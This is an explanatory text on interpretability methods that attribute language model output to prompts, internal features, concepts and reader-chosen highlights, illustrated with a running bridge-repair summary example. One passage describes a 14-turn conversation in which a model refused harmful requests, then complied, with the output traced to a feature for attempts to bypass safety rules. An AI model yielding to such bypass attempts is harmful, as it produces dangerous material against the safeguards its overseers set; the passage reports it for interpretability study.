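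Drawing new continuations also takes much more computation than AttriCoT, which needs only about one run per segment and generates no text. For a 100-segment response, drawing 50 continuations per segment would mean generating 5,000 texts, many nearly as long as the original.

A sensible compromise is to find a few candidate sources with a fixed-text method and resample only for those. For sentence 3 of the bridge summary, CAGE or FlashTrace could identify the price as a likely source. The user would then delete the price, have the model rewrite the summary 20 times from sentence 2 onward, and count how many versions still say that a beam has to wait. The user would also need 20 rewrites that keep the price for comparison, because the model might sometimes leave out that conclusion even when the price is there.

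## Attributing output to internal features and concepts

The methods described so far attribute output to text in the prompt or the generated prefix. This works well for a particular claim, such as the number of beams the city can afford, but less well for qualities of a whole response, such as an alarmed tone or a tendency to flatter the reader, because no single word expresses them. Other methods therefore attribute output to features inside the model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that, ideally, people can recognize and name, such as "financial advice" or "apology".

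### From activations to features

A transformer represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, each activation has 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, one for each feature, and rewrites every activation as a sum of only a few of them. Suppose an activation is (2, 2) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The sum 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) would reproduce the activation, but 2 × (1, 1) does so with a single feature. For an activation x, a common type of SAE computes

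z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights (W and b) so that the reconstruction x̂ is as close as possible to x. Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the texts in which that feature is most active and asking for a description.

A transcoder imitates one step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes an activation without showing how the model computed it. In each layer, after the attention heads, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each token. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and reproduces its output using a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that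 layer and all later ones. This makes the results simpler, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers.

### A feature graph for one token

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to build a feature graph, which links features to one another and to the output token. (The influence graphs described earlier link sentences.) They build it in five steps:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The result is called a replacement model.
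2. Run the original model on the prompt, and freeze the attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale activations.
3. Add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each token and layer.
4. Compute how much each node contributes directly to each later one.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output token.

The error nodes are necessary because the replacement model only roughly approximates the original. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or had a probability above 80%. With the error nodes and frozen values, the output matches exactly, but only for the prompt being analyzed.

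Freezing also makes the edges easy to compute. Once the attention weights and rescaling factors are fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear:

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. When a model writes "five" in the bridge summary, for example, a feature for "how many the money will buy" might receive 1.2 from a feature for unit prices, 0.8 from one for budgets and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 2.3. The 0.3 can't be traced further, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

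Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. In one example, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", given its first letter, N. The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output "DAG", but shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects the attention weights, which the graph doesn't explain.

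The original model could also reach the same output in a different way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of features and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The two mostly agreed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a partial view of the model's steps. The software it introduced, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone repeat this check on open models by setting a feature to a chosen value and observing the output.

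Long texts make these graphs impractical. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behavior, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. With 128 active features in each of four layers, a 670-token report has about 343,000 possible nodes, not counting the prompt. That graph would explain only the last token, and each of the other 669 tokens would need a separate graph.

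### Averaging over a whole turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (June 2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe each turn of a conversation with one set of features. A turn is one message from the user or the model. They average the activations over all the tokens T in the turn,

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

and train an ordinary SAE on these averages. The rest of the method can stay the same because an average has as many numbers as a single activation.

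Averaging activations over a text preserves the values of features that stay active throughout and shrinks those of features that are active only briefly. Suppose a feature for formal tone has an activation of 1 at each of the 43 words in the bridge summary, and a feature for rust has an activation of 10 at the word "rust" and zero elsewhere. The formal tone feature averages 1, and the rust feature averages 0.23.

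Der and colleagues trained several SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for a public collection of chats. The turn-averaged version learned 32,768 features from about 1.6 million turns and uses 128 of them to describe each turn. The table shows reconstruction errors, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than outputting zeros:

| Type of SAE | Error on the average of a turn | Error on single tokens |
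|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The per-token SAE has an error of 0.355 because an average looks unlike the single activations it was trained on. This error isn't evidence that per-token features describe a turn badly, since researchers would normally run this SAE on every token and add up the results.

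The nested version does both jobs with one SAE. Half of its features, the inner group, have to reconstruct the average, while all of them together have to reconstruct each token:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner‖²

The weight α sets the balance between the two goals, and Der and colleagues set it to 1. The decoupled version uses two SAEs, one for the average and one for what remains of each token after the average is subtracted. This version isn't suitable for tracing influence, because the second SAE can't respond when a turn-level feature is strengthened. Strengthening the feature shifts every token equally, and subtracting the average removes that shift.

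Turn-level features can reflect an error that per-token features do not. In one example, a model answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The active turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The per-token features covered digits and numerical reasoning, but none concerned errors. The nested SAE also had a feature for wrong answers to puzzles.

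This doesn't prove that the model internally represented its answer as wrong. If models in the training data usually failed at digit puzzles, a feature that detected the puzzles themselves would get the same label. A simple check would be to replace 95 with 88 and see whether the feature becomes less active.

Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, but they also compared the feature lists for 2,000 turns. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged which of two lists described a turn more completely. Turn-averaged features won 88% of these comparisons on average. But the result depends on how the judge is set up. When they wrote the start of the judge's answer for it, which is a common way to control the format, its choices were no better than chance.

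Turn-averaged features also seemed to work on documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the length of an average training example. For a paper on rendering grass, the turn-averaged features included computer graphics, which the per-token features missed. The two documents were selected from about 50, so the evidence is weak.

Averaging features over a turn discards the details of individual words. In another test, the judge had to pick which of ten turns a feature list described. It was right 95% of the time with per-token features, ranked by their highest activation, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged ones. In the bridge summary, a turn-level feature might represent city budgets but probably not the "five". Averaging also discards word order and gives every token the same weight, even though models sometimes store a summary of a sentence at its full stop.

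### Graphs between turns

A feature graph built from turn-averaged features has nodes for each turn instead of each token. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, this reduces the possible nodes in four layers from 128,000 to about 5,000. The weight of the edge from feature A to feature B is A's activation multiplied by the average effect that a small push in A's direction has on B.

A turn can be any stretch of text, so Der and colleagues treated each paragraph of a 12-paragraph system prompt as a turn. They wrote eight questions that each called for the instruction in one paragraph. Compared with a neutral question, that paragraph's share of the credit rose in all eight cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When the user asked for 347 × 28, the share for the paragraph that required step-by-step working rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below an equal share of 8.3%. Someone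 looking only at the raw shares would have missed this paragraph, so the comparison is essential. Per-token features gave almost the same increases.

A longer example had 14 turns, in which the model first refused harmful requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. Der and colleagues then traced the strongest links by hand from the repetitive output to a feature for attempts to bypass safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token features, the same search led to the features "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

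That path is easier to understand, but it may still be wrong. To test the edges, Der and colleagues pushed the source feature at every token in its turn and measured the change in the target. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations, with three types of SAE, making 36,000 interventions in total. The effect was almost always in the predicted direction. Its size matched the prediction less well for turn-averaged features than for the other two types, and the match got worse for all three as conversations grew from two turns to six. That is a concern for long texts, where these graphs would be most useful.

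Two further measures show how much of the computation the features cover. Completeness here is the share of influence on the nodes that comes from features and input tokens instead of error nodes. (In the earlier tests, completeness meant that scores add up to the change in output.) Replacement is the share of paths from input to output that avoid error nodes. The nested SAE did best on both, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged one. The turn-averaged graphs are the easiest to read but leave the most unexplained. The nested version looks like the better choice for tracing influence, although its feature lists did worse in the judged comparisons.

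### Grouping and naming the nodes

Another way to simplify a graph is to merge features that have the same function. An experienced researcher may need two hours to do this for one prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the process by observing how each feature behaves on a few related prompts.

Their main example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a small model, Gemma-2-2B, completes with "Austin". A language model writes several similar prompts, called probes, about the same concepts. Software records where each feature is most active and uses fixed rules to give it one of four roles:

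- A dictionary feature responds to the same word each time, such as "Texas".
- A concept feature responds to a family of related words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the prompt.
- An output feature is active just before a certain word and makes that word more probable.

Features with the same role and name form a group. The probes matter because one prompt can be misleading. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active at "is" and looks like a detector for that word. In the probes, it is also active at "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so the software names it "Say (capital)".

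The software put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. The groups had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a graph labeled by hand. But the hand-labeled graph used only 21 features, and a larger set will usually cover more.

A better test of the names is to change the features and check whether the output changes as the names suggest. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the feature groups for each prompt's state and capital, and strengthened those for Texas and Austin. The model switched to "Austin" in 40 cases with the automatic groups, 38 with the hand-labeled ones and none with random features. Choosing the most influential features regardless of their names worked in only six cases.

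On larger sets of swaps, the success rate was 73% for state capitals, 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. With random features, it never exceeded 8%. Birardi and Paulo kept the best of up to seven combinations of groups for each swap and tried only three random sets, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain. All the prompts were short and had a known answer. The same test would be harder to set up for a long report, where a sentence may have no obvious counterpart to swap in.

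### Explaining a concept instead of a token

Sometimes we need to explain how a model recognized something in its input, rather than why it produced the next token. Suppose a model reads a harassment report that quotes an insult and continues with the harmless word "removed". A graph for "removed" doesn't show how the model recognized the insult. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) builds a graph for the recognition itself.

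They first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations. Its score is

S = θ · x

where θ is the direction the probe has learned for the concept and x is the activation. The score then replaces the output token as the target of the graph, and the rest of the method stays the same.

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the concept and one for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

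| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | | 41.9 | |
| Only in the concept graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |

The model seems to use largely separate features to recognize toxicity and to choose the next word. The separation is weaker for truthfulness. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the concept features left the truthfulness score unchanged, so the result doesn't hold for every concept and model.

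The graphs also showed that some probes depend on features unrelated to the concept they are meant to detect. The most informative feature for sentiment was active in 87 of 100 prompts, and about equally for positive and negative ones. It seemed to detect that the text was a film review. An important feature for falsehood responded to place names, because many false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country. A probe can therefore be accurate on its test data without having learned the intended concept.

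This approach could be useful for long texts because the score is linear. The average score over a passage equals the score of its average activation, so one graph could in principle explain why a whole paragraph sounds negative. Palit and colleagues tested only one position at a time in short prompts.

### A model built from concepts

SAEs and transcoders describe a model after it has been trained. Guide Labs instead built concepts into the model itself (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that writes text in blocks, filling in several masked tokens at a time. Guide Labs says in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that users can trace any group of generated tokens to the prompt, to concepts and to training data.

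Concepts enter after the last transformer layer, where a module splits each activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,700 concepts with labels.
- û is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model found without labels.
- ε is the residual, or whatever the other two leave over.

The last step from h to the score of a token y (its logit) is linear, so the three parts contribute separately:

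logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

When the model writes "five", the concept "arithmetic" might have an activation of 0.8 and a direction that adds 1.5 to the logit at full strength, so its score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the unlabeled concepts add 0.9 and the residual adds 0.4, the logit is 2.5. To explain a longer passage, the software adds up each concept's scores over the tokens. If "arithmetic" scores 0.1 for each of the next two words, its total for "five new beams" is 1.4.

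Language models supplied the labels. They tagged 44 million short passages, software merged the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labeled the whole training text. The labels apply to passages, not tokens, so training uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

p(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training pushes this number up if the passage has the label and down if it doesn't.

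Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients to attribute output to the prompt. The baseline is the mask token instead of zeros, because the model's training includes masked tokens throughout. But the method also passes through mixtures of a mask and a real token, which don't occur in training. To attribute output to training data, Steerling-8B searches for similar passages. The technical paper states that this measures similarity and not causation, although the release post refers to the training data that "drove the output".

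In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts with the highest scores for part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". The last describes the answer's style, which attribution to the prompt would not identify.

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the model's logits on average, and the residual for the rest. This figure includes unlabeled concepts, so the share from labeled concepts is smaller. Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks, which is better evidence than the logit share that the model relies on the concept module. The model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B and 60.0 for Llama 3 8B, so getting its explanations means using a much weaker model than today's best.

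### Do the labeled concepts drive the output?

In a post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a user of the forum LessWrong objected that training features to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

Taken literally, this doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, because its concepts add directly to the logits. If the activation of "arithmetic" falls by 0.1 at that point, the logit of "five" falls by exactly 0.15. But the sum would be exact even if the labels were meaningless, since the residual accounts for any difference. The more serious possibility is that a concept's activation carries information its label doesn't mention, which researchers call concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's score would correctly measure its effect, but the label would mislead the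 reader.

Leakage can be severe in image classifiers that use the same idea. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test that shuffled the concept labels among the training images. Two of four models then did no better than chance, and a third did only slightly better. The fourth, LF-CBM, was almost as accurate as with the true labels, because it had encoded the answer in small differences in the activations of concepts whose labels were now meaningless. Steerling-8B also uses continuous activations, so it could leak in the same way.

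Another test replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones. This should make a model more accurate if it uses concepts as intended, but one classifier in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) became less accurate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) links such erratic behavior to leakage, because the correction overwrites the information hidden in the predicted concepts.

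Steerling-8B scores 96.2% at detecting its labeled concepts, where guessing would score 50%. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that accurate detection doesn't guarantee that predictions depend on the concepts as labeled. It adds that paths around the labeled concepts are another source of leakage. In Steerling-8B, the unlabeled concepts and the residual are such paths.

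To reduce leakage, Guide Labs replaced the predicted concepts with the labeled ones at least half the time during pretraining, so the model had less opportunity to encode extra information in them. But it phased this out in the last stage of training, which may have weakened the protection. Guide Labs tracks four interpretability measures, but none of them involves shuffling labels or correcting concepts. Either test would address the objection more directly.

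Steering, which adds a concept's direction to the model's activations, offers some evidence about the concept's causal effect. Guide Labs steered a model and had a language model rate how strongly the new text expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. After pretraining, steering averaged 1.07, compared with 0.91 for asking for the concept in the prompt. But the quality of the text fell, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the average to 1.25. This training makes the model easier to control, but the higher score is weak evidence about ordinary output because the model learned to respond to steering separately.

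The labeled concepts do contribute to the output, but there is little evidence that the labels describe everything they contribute. The scores also describe only the final step. They can show that "Risk and Danger" made certain words more probable, but not how the earlier layers computed that concept.

### Tone, persona and error

Features have the clearest advantage over input attribution when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A list of features can reveal that a response is flattering, theatrical or full of doubtful statistics, while deleting a paragraph from the input only measures how much that paragraph changed the response's probability.

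Der and colleagues tested this with opposite instructions, such as "be poetic" and "be plain", and looked for turn-averaged features that were far more active with the first than with the second. The table shows the top-ranked feature for four traits:

| Requested trait | Label of the top feature | Times more active |
|---|---|---|
| Poetic | "Assistant generating creative poems, verses, and rhyming content" | 610 |
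| Flattering | "Friendly farewell and closing pleasantries from assistant" | 76 |
| Concise | "Mixed safety refusals and borderline harmful content responses" | 138 |
| Inventing facts | "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events" | 45 |

The first label fits perfectly and the second is reasonable. The third has no obvious connection to concise writing, and the fourth is nearly the opposite of what the model was told to do. Better labels appeared further down each list, but a reader who didn't know the instructions would have had trouble choosing among them.

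A convincing label is not enough to show that a feature matters. Labels usually come from a feature's strongest examples, 25 of them in this study, and may not fit weaker activity. Guide Labs cites research in which SAEs trained from different random starting points found different features. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study in which automatic labels scored about as well for a model with random weights as for a trained one. Swapping features and comparing the results with those for random features, as Birardi and Paulo did, is a much better test.

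Ablation can trace a false sentence, such as the one about cancelling route 14, to the passage that the model misread. A feature for false statements would at best indicate that something is wrong, without identifying the claim or its source. This could still be valuable in a long report, where nobody would check every sentence.

The two approaches can also be combined. If a report flatters its reader, software could delete each paragraph of the prompt in turn, keep the report fixed and measure how much the average activity of a flattery feature falls. This would link a quality of the whole text to a particular instruction, provided someone had first checked that the feature responds to flattery.

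## Letting the reader choose the passage to explain

Most people who read a long report want to check only certain parts of it, such as a number that looks wrong or a claim that a decision depends on. Hirsch and colleagues argue that a system can't predict which parts these will be, so it should find sources only for the words a reader highlights.

The generated sentences in their tests contained 2.6 atomic facts on average, and attributing a whole sentence gives the reader the sources for all of them. For sentence 2 of the bridge summary, a reader who doubts only the $2 million would also get the source for the price of a beam. Automatic methods that explain shorter spans can instead return only part of the evidence, so the reader has to search the surrounding text for the rest.

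### From a highlight to a source passage

LAQuer, short for Localized Attribution Queries, has three steps:

1. The reader highlights one or more pieces of the generated text, from a single word to the whole response.
2. A language model decontextualizes the highlight, rewriting it as a statement that makes sense alone.
3. Software finds passages in the source documents that support the rewritten statement.

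Suppose a reader highlights sentence 3 of the bridge summary, "One of the six will therefore have to wait." "One" stands for a beam, but the sentence doesn't mention beams. A search for the highlighted words might return "Replacing one beam costs $400,000" just because it contains "one". Step 2 would add that "One" refers to one of the rusty beams on the Mill Street Bridge. These details come from sentence 1, so the software also highlights the matching words there. If the summary has citations for each sentence, the search can include the citations for sentence 1.

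The source passages have to make sense on their own too. Hirsch and colleagues require that the passages, read together, entail the rewritten statement and contain nothing unnecessary. The sentence "They found rust on six steel beams" is not enough because it doesn't identify the bridge. The software would also have to return the sentence before it, which names the bridge, and the sentences with the budget and the price, which imply that the city can afford only five beams.

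Because this search goes straight to the documents, it can find the price even though the model took the "five" from sentence 2.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two ways of finding the passages. The first is to give a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a prompt with the documents, the statement and three worked examples. The model has to copy the supporting passages word for word, keeping them as short as possible. If a copied passage doesn't match the documents, the software looks for a close match, then repeats the request up to five times. If every attempt fails, it returns the citations that came with the text or, if there are none, all the documents.

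The second way compares hidden states, another name for a model's activations. It follows a 2024 method by Phukan and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B reads the documents and the finished text in one pass, and software compares the activations u and v of two tokens by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For u = (2, 1) and v = (3, 1), it is 7 / 7.07 = 0.99. For u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), it is 5 / 7.07 = 0.71.

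The software first drops highlighted tokens that have no match in the documents with a similarity above 0.7, since these are probably connecting words that the model added. It averages the activations of the remaining tokens and finds the document tokens most similar to that average. It then tries windows of up to 30 tokens around each of these and returns the window whose average activation is most similar to that of the remaining highlighted tokens.

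### How well the search works

Hirsch and colleagues tested both approaches on summaries of several news articles (65 examples) and long answers to questions (45 examples). They took ten facts from each text as highlights. They then used a natural language inference model to check whether the returned passages supported each fact, both as worded in the text and in its decontextualized form. They also checked some decontextualized facts themselves, using 20 examples for each condition.

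The table shows the results for texts generated without citations. The support scores are the percentage of facts that the passages supported:

| Text and passages returned | Content words to read | Support, original wording | Support, decontextualized | Support, researchers' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all documents | 1,682 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Summaries, prompting | 32 | 62.5 | 49.7 | 39.0 |
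| Summaries, hidden states | 28 | 18.0 | 13.1 | |
| Long answers, all documents | 4,637 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 90.9 |
| Long answers, prompting | 38 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Long answers, hidden states | 25 | 19.0 | 18.0 | |

Prompting greatly reduces the reading, but it often omits the evidence. The researchers judged that the full documents supported more than 90% of the decontextualized facts in both tasks, while the selected passages supported 39% in summaries and about 60% in long answers. They noticed that the model often left out a document's broader theme. In the bridge example, it would return the sentence about rust without the one that names the bridge.

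For long answers, the automatic scores probably greatly understate this loss. The inference model accepted only 71% of the facts when it had the full documents, perhaps because it handles such long texts poorly. When a model had cited whole documents in its answers, narrowing those citations to short passages even raised the automatic score, from 50.8 to 56.8. A short passage can't contain more support than the document it comes from, so at least part of that increase must come from the inference model.

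Hidden-state similarity failed in most cases. One of the passages it returned for a highlight about contentious issues in a coming Supreme Court term was about Lois Lerner, a tax official in an unrelated scandal. A similar method did much better in the tests by Ding and colleagues, where it only had to pick the right passage for answers that mostly copied the documents. In LAQuer, the method has to find the exact words that support a fact, and those words may be in several places.

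The full documents are also an easy baseline to beat on length, because nobody checks one number by reading thousands of words. A harder comparison is with Attribute First, a 2024 method that makes a model select source passages before it writes and then base each sentence on some of them. Every sentence therefore comes with a short list of passages, and the reader doesn't have to highlight anything:

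| Method | Content words | Support, original wording | Support, decontextualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Attribute First | 33 | 80.3 | 58.0 |
| Summaries, LAQuer prompting on ordinary text | 32 | 62.5 | 49.7 |
| Long answers, Attribute First | 43 | 88.0 | 83.9 |
| Long answers, LAQuer prompting on ordinary text | 38 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The automatic method supported more of the facts for about the same amount of reading, but the two methods explained different texts. The researchers' own judgments favored Attribute First for summaries (54.3 against 39.0) and LAQuer for long answers (59.5 against 53.6), with too few examples to show which method is better. Attribute First requires control over how the model writes, while LAQuer can explain a text that already exists.

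LAQuer and Attribute First can be combined. When LAQuer searched only the passages from Attribute First, it shortened them to 15 words for summaries and 17 for long answers, with support scores of 71.5 and 83.0 for the original wording. The average prompt for a summary also shrank from about 25,700 characters to 2,800, so each search took much less compute. But the search can't recover anything that Attribute First left out. For decontextualized facts in summaries, the support score was only 42.4.

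### How much reading it saves

Hirsch and colleagues say that explaining one fact instead of a whole sentence reduces the text a user has to read by 54%. They calculate this from 128 characters for a fact and 278.5 for a sentence. But their table gives 231.4 characters for a sentence when the sources are short spans. The figure of 278.5 is for a single fact when the sources are whole sentences. With the correct figure, the saving is about 45%:

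| Unit of source text | Characters for one fact | Characters for a whole sentence | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short spans | 128.0 | 231.4 | 45% |
| Sentences | 278.5 | 485.1 | 43% |
| Documents | 4,679.5 | 7,226.6 | 35% |

A saving of 45% is still useful, but these figures come from links that people made by hand between summaries and their sources, so they are what a reader would save if the software made no mistakes. Using short spans instead of whole source sentences saves slightly more, 52% for a generated sentence, and doesn't require readers to highlight anything.

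The saving also depends on what the reader highlights. In sentence 2 of the bridge summary, highlighting only "five new beams" would save nothing, because explaining those words requires the same sources as explaining the whole sentence.

### Highlights without readers

No readers took part in these tests. GPT-4o split each sentence into atomic facts, and a program matched each fact's words to the sentence to produce a highlight. About two thirds of the facts were simple clauses, and most of the others were phrases.

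Real highlights could be harder to explain than the simulated ones. A reader might mark half a clause, or an adjective that seems too strong. LAQuer allows a highlight to cover pieces of several sentences, but each simulated fact came from a single sentence. The tests therefore don't cover claims spread over several sentences, such as the budget falling one beam short. The researchers also sampled facts at random, whereas readers presumably concentrate on statements they doubt, which may be false more often.

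False statements are a particular problem because GPT-4o is prompted to find passages that fully support the statement, with no instructions for when there are none. If a reader highlighted the invented claim "The city is cancelling route 14", the software would probably return the bus notice or, after five failed attempts, all the documents. In the tests on texts without citations, it returned sources for every highlight. The reader would have to notice that the passages didn't support the claim.

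LAQuer also finds passages that support a statement, whether or not they influenced the model that wrote the text. GPT-4o is prompted for the passages "from which the output sentence was generated", but it is given only the documents and the finished text. If the model wrote a statement from memory, LAQuer would still return any passage that supports it. The hidden-state version has the same limitation, because it compares Llama's hidden states for two pieces of text and doesn't test how removing the source would change the output.

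A tool can also apply an influence method such as ContextCite or AT2 to the same highlighted passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that influenced it don't support it, so the tool could find both the supporting sources and the influential ones and warn the reader when they differ.

### Choosing a span and scoring it with gradients

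An earlier tool already let people select the words to explain, but it was meant for developers who write prompts. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe a browser interface that works like this:

1. The user enters a prompt and gets a response from the model.
2. The user chooses a unit: tokens, words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or a custom pattern.
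3. The user clicks on one or more units of the response.
4. The interface colors all the earlier text, with darker colors for higher scores.

The scores come from gradients. Let f be the model's score for the selected words and eᵢ the embedding of an earlier token. The user can choose between two formulas:

gradient norm: scoreᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖

gradient times input: scoreᵢ = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

If a token's embedding is (1, −1) and the gradient is (3, 4), the gradient norm is 5 and the dot product of the gradient and the embedding is 3 − 4 = −1. The gradient norm measures only how sensitive the output is to a token, while the dot product can also give negative scores. Both need only one backward pass per selection, so the tool is fast enough for interactive use.

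The interface adds up the token scores within each unit, so switching from words to paragraphs doesn't require running the model again. But sums favor long units. A 20-word sentence with a score of 0.1 per word gets 2.0, while a four-word sentence with 0.4 per word gets 1.6. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important, though they did not find this to be a major problem in their examples.

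In one case, a developer builds a feature that recommends dishes, and the model tells someone who can't eat eggs that quiche Lorraine is "worth trying". The developer clicks on this sentence, and the interface highlights a line from an example in the prompt. The line explains that an onion soup contains onions, which the customer in the example dislikes. The mistake is in the next line, which recommends the soup anyway, so the developer has to read the text around the highlighted line to find it. The developer then corrects the example and runs the prompt again.

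Another example shows that a clearer explanation doesn't always lead to a better answer. A model made a mistake in a maths problem, and the attribution scores were spread evenly over many numbers in the prompt. After the developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt, the scores concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the model still got the answer wrong.

The earlier text includes the model's own words, so if a user clicked on sentence 3 of the bridge summary, the "five" in sentence 2 would probably get a high score. The user could then click on "five" to look for the price of a beam. CAGE does this kind of tracing automatically, but a user doing it by hand can follow just the "five" and ignore the rest of sentence 2.

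Users can also replace the response with one they expected. If a developer thought the summary should say "six new beams", the interface could show which parts of the prompt matter most for that wording.

Tenney and colleagues present case studies, not an experiment with users, and caution that most methods of this kind don't predict how a model will behave when its input changes. Developers can deal with this by editing the prompt and running it again, as in the quiche example. Someone who only wants to check a finished report is less likely to. Boyle and colleagues object that users can pick from preset units or write a search pattern but can't freely mark their own segments.

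Later tools extended this idea. *PromptExp* (2024) lets users define components of a prompt, such as the instructions or an example, and shows scores for words, sentences or components. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) offers gradient and ablation scores, and has a second model describe the colored map in words. The description makes the map easier to read, but it could contain errors of its own.

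### What readers select

There seems to be no published study of which passages people choose when they want AI-written text explained. The closest evidence comes from Glasp, a service for highlighting web pages. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Personal Salience*, tried to predict which sentences of an article a particular reader had marked. They scored each prediction by average precision, which is 1 if all the marked sentences are ranked first:

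| Basis for the prediction | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Other readers' marks on the same article | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.5, given the reader's earlier highlights | 0.247 |
| Similarity to the reader's earlier highlights | 0.172 |
| Similarity to another reader's earlier highlights | 0.155 |
| Random order | 0.109 |

Knowing a reader's history hardly helped, which supports the view that a system can't predict what an individual wants to check. Other readers' marks helped most, but there are none for a report that a model has just written for one person.

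Even with many readers, one list of popular passages would not suit them all. *Factions Within, Uncertain Across* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) examined 75 articles and, in 88% of them, found groups of readers who marked similar sentences more often than chance would explain. The study could not determine whether the same people group together across articles.

The position of a reader's last highlight predicts the next one better than sentence popularity does. *Reading Position Is the Baseline to Beat* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 7,343 cases in which someone had made a first highlight on a page. In 47% of cases, the next highlight was among the five sentences just below the first one. It was among the five most popular sentences in 26% of cases, and a random choice would succeed in about 9%. If people check AI-written text in a similar way, a tool could compute explanations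 for the next few sentences in advance and often have the right one ready.

Readers' highlights on web pages may well not show which passages they would want explained, because people highlight for other reasons. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) treats highlights only as a record of what readers chose to keep, and notes that readers tend to highlight long sentences near the start of a page. Someone checking a summary might instead select a surprising number near the end, even if they would not want to save it.

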